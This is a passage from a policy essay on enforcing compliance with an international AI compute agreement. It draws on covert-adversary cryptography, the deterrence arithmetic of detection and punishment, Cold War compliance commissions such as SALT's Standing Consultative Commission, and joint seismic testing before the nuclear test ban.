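A state that cheats while staying in an agreement presumably wants its rival to keep complying, so it has to hide the violation. Cryptographers call a participant like this a covert adversary, meaning one that will break the rules if it expects to get away with it but would rather not be caught. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* studies such participants in computations that combine several parties' secret inputs.

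Older methods either assumed that participants would follow the rules while trying to learn each other's secrets, which offers little protection, or guarded against any behavior, which takes a great deal of computation. Aumann and Lindell design methods that expose cheating with at least a chosen probability, which they call the deterrence factor. In their main example, one party prepares two encrypted versions of a program and the other opens one at random to check it, which gives a factor of one half. Preparing ten versions and opening nine raises the factor to nine tenths.

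Whether this deters a state depends on what happens after detection. Suppose it gains G from a violation that goes unpunished and loses L if punished. If p is the chance of detection and q is the chance that a penalty follows, cheating does not pay when

p × q ≥ G / (G + L)

If the penalty is four times the gain from cheating, the chance of detecting a violation multiplied by the chance that punishment follows must be at least 20 per cent. Detecting one violation in five is enough if punishment always follows. If it follows only half the time, inspectors must detect two in five, and if it follows one time in five, they must detect every violation. If punishment is rarer than that, even perfect inspections will not deter cheating, though they will still record it.

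Aumann and Lindell also consider it crucial that the method almost never accuse an honest participant, because otherwise a cheat could blame an anomaly in the system. Checks on AI chips would not meet this standard at the first alarm. The ladder gets closer to it, but more slowly. A government that is only 32 per cent sure will hesitate to punish, which lowers q.

A participant might blame a failed check on a computer crash. Participants can save their inputs and messages to disk as they go, so an honest one can restart from the same point. A crash that also destroys the disk at the critical moment would be highly suspicious. An AI agreement could likewise require a second copy of all records in another building.

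*Calling Out Cheaters* extends the method to give a party that detects cheating a certificate it can publish. The certificate proves the cheating to outsiders without revealing the honest party's secrets, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. According to the paper, fear of public humiliation should deter cheating even when the chance of detection is small. Inspectors could similarly publish a signed commitment that did not match the record behind it. This would prove that the record was wrong, but not that anyone had falsified it on purpose.

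### Settling disputes in private

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with ambiguous findings in private. In 1972 they created the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss compliance with SALT I and related agreements. It met at least twice a year, and neither side could publish its proceedings without the other's consent. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that this privacy had made the exchanges fairly candid.

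| Dispute | What the accused state did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Extra Soviet missile silos, 1973 | Said that they were launch-control posts | The US agreed after more intelligence and talks, and closed the matter in 1977 |
| Soviet air-defence radar apparently tracking missiles, 1973–74 | Denied any forbidden test | The activity stopped soon after the US raised it |
| Late dismantling of 41 Soviet launchers, 1976 | Admitted the delay before the US raised it | The Soviets finished by the promised date and held back new submarines from sea trials until then |
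| American shelters over missile silos | Said that they kept out the weather | The US shrank them by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979 |

In several of these cases, a state changed what it was doing while insisting it had done nothing wrong, which would have been harder in public. The commission also gave each side a place to volunteer evidence. When Soviet officials questioned how the Americans had dismantled a missile-defence site in Montana, the Americans showed them before-and-after photographs.

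The commission was less useful where the treaty was vague. SALT I restricted "heavy" missiles, but the two sides had never agreed on a definition. When the Soviet Union deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the light missile it followed, the United States could object but could not call it a violation. The negotiators agreed on a definition in SALT II.

This record comes from an administration that was asking the Senate to approve SALT II and so had reason to present the commission as a success. Later disputes went worse. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and in 1985 it declared the radar a violation of the treaty on missile defences. After the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Ronald Reagan complained that extensive exchanges in the commission had failed to correct Soviet violations, a statement repeated in the State Department's *National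 Security Decision Directive 260*. The Soviet Union did not admit that the radar was a violation until 1989.

The INF Treaty had its own commission. The State Department declared Russia in violation in 2014, after at least a year of meetings on the subject, but the United States did not call a meeting of the commission until two years later. Russia never admitted the violation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

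### Do governments look the other way?

Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, takes this history as proof that democracies do not enforce arms control. She argues that governments that have promoted a treaty do not want to admit it failed, because doing so would damage the treaty and their own reputations and might require more military spending. She quotes Fred Iklé, later a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, who warned that "detecting violations is not enough" because the response is what matters.

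Dodge concludes that better technical checks cannot solve a problem of political will. Her most striking example is the battleship *Bismarck*, which Germany said displaced 35,000 tons when the true figure was 41,700. The British navy at first rejected its own intelligence service's estimates, and the Admiralty official who vouched for German good faith had helped negotiate the naval treaty with Germany. Dodge also notes that after the First World War the Allies had almost unlimited access to Germany for several years and still did not enforce the limits on its forces.

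The Los Angeles Times article *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record* defends the commission, crediting it with resolving questionable practices by both sides to their mutual satisfaction. The SALT I cases support this, at least for small breaches and misunderstandings. A government can also have good reasons to let a minor violation pass. The Soviet Union once incorrectly reported that it had properly dismantled some test launchers. The launchers had no strategic value, so American officials raised the matter mainly to encourage accurate reports in future.

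Dodge's criticism is much stronger when a violation serves an important military purpose. Talks did not persuade Russia to give up its missile, and she attributes the Soviet admission over Krasnoyarsk to political change in Moscow rather than American pressure. She is less convincing when she treats enforcement as almost hopeless, because the United States eventually left the INF Treaty, which penalized Russia. But the withdrawal came five years after the finding of a violation, and in that time a violator with 32,000 chips could complete about twenty training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

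An AI agreement therefore needs a deadline for explanations and an automatic consequence for missing it. One modest model is the case of the late Soviet launchers, in which the new submarines had to wait until the old launchers were gone. Similarly, a data centre could stay switched off until its operator explained the failure. Daley proposes graduated consequences, such as tougher inspections or the suspension of reciprocal market access. Baker and colleagues add partial penalties for violations that are too ambiguous to punish in full, so that a state cannot make progress through a series of them.

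Small, reversible penalties also do less harm when the accused state turns out to be innocent. As Dodge points out, one American administration cannot bind the next to a particular response. Automatic penalties do not remove that problem, but they force a government that wants to overlook a violation to make a visible decision to do so.

### Testing the checks before a treaty

All of this depends on knowing how often the checks fail for innocent reasons, and the rates used here are invented. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need to run about 30,000 checks on honest work without a false alarm. Both states would also have to believe the result, which is a good reason to run the tests together.

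Seismologists did something similar for a ban on nuclear tests. On 22 July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could cooperate in detecting underground explosions, according to Console's *The GSE Story*. The group's report to the Conference on Disarmament shows that experts from 32 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, presented national work to it. In 1987 the experts agreed on a large international experiment in exchanging and analysing seismic data. A third technical test began full-scale operation in January 1995, the year before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature.

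The group shows that rivals can test equipment together before their governments agree on a treaty, and its work became part of the treaty's monitoring system. But this took two decades, during which earthquakes did not change. AI chips and training methods change every year or two, so a programme that long would end up certifying checks for equipment no longer in use.

The short test cycles that Daley proposes would avoid this. He adds that the testers should agree beforehand on what kinds of cheating to simulate, disclose who pays for the tests and let independent groups repeat them. They could publish some results, but a vetted panel would have to handle the more sensitive ones, because a full account of how each check failed would also show how to evade it.

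The AI pilots described earlier, such as the one with Google and AVERI, are a start, but they brought together companies, auditors and a friendly government's institute. A closer counterpart to the seismic tests would have American and Chinese engineers each build the small demonstration that Cankaya and colleagues propose. A separate team could then secretly introduce hardware faults, clerical errors and real violations. The engineers would have to tell these apart using only the records available to them at each step of the ladder.
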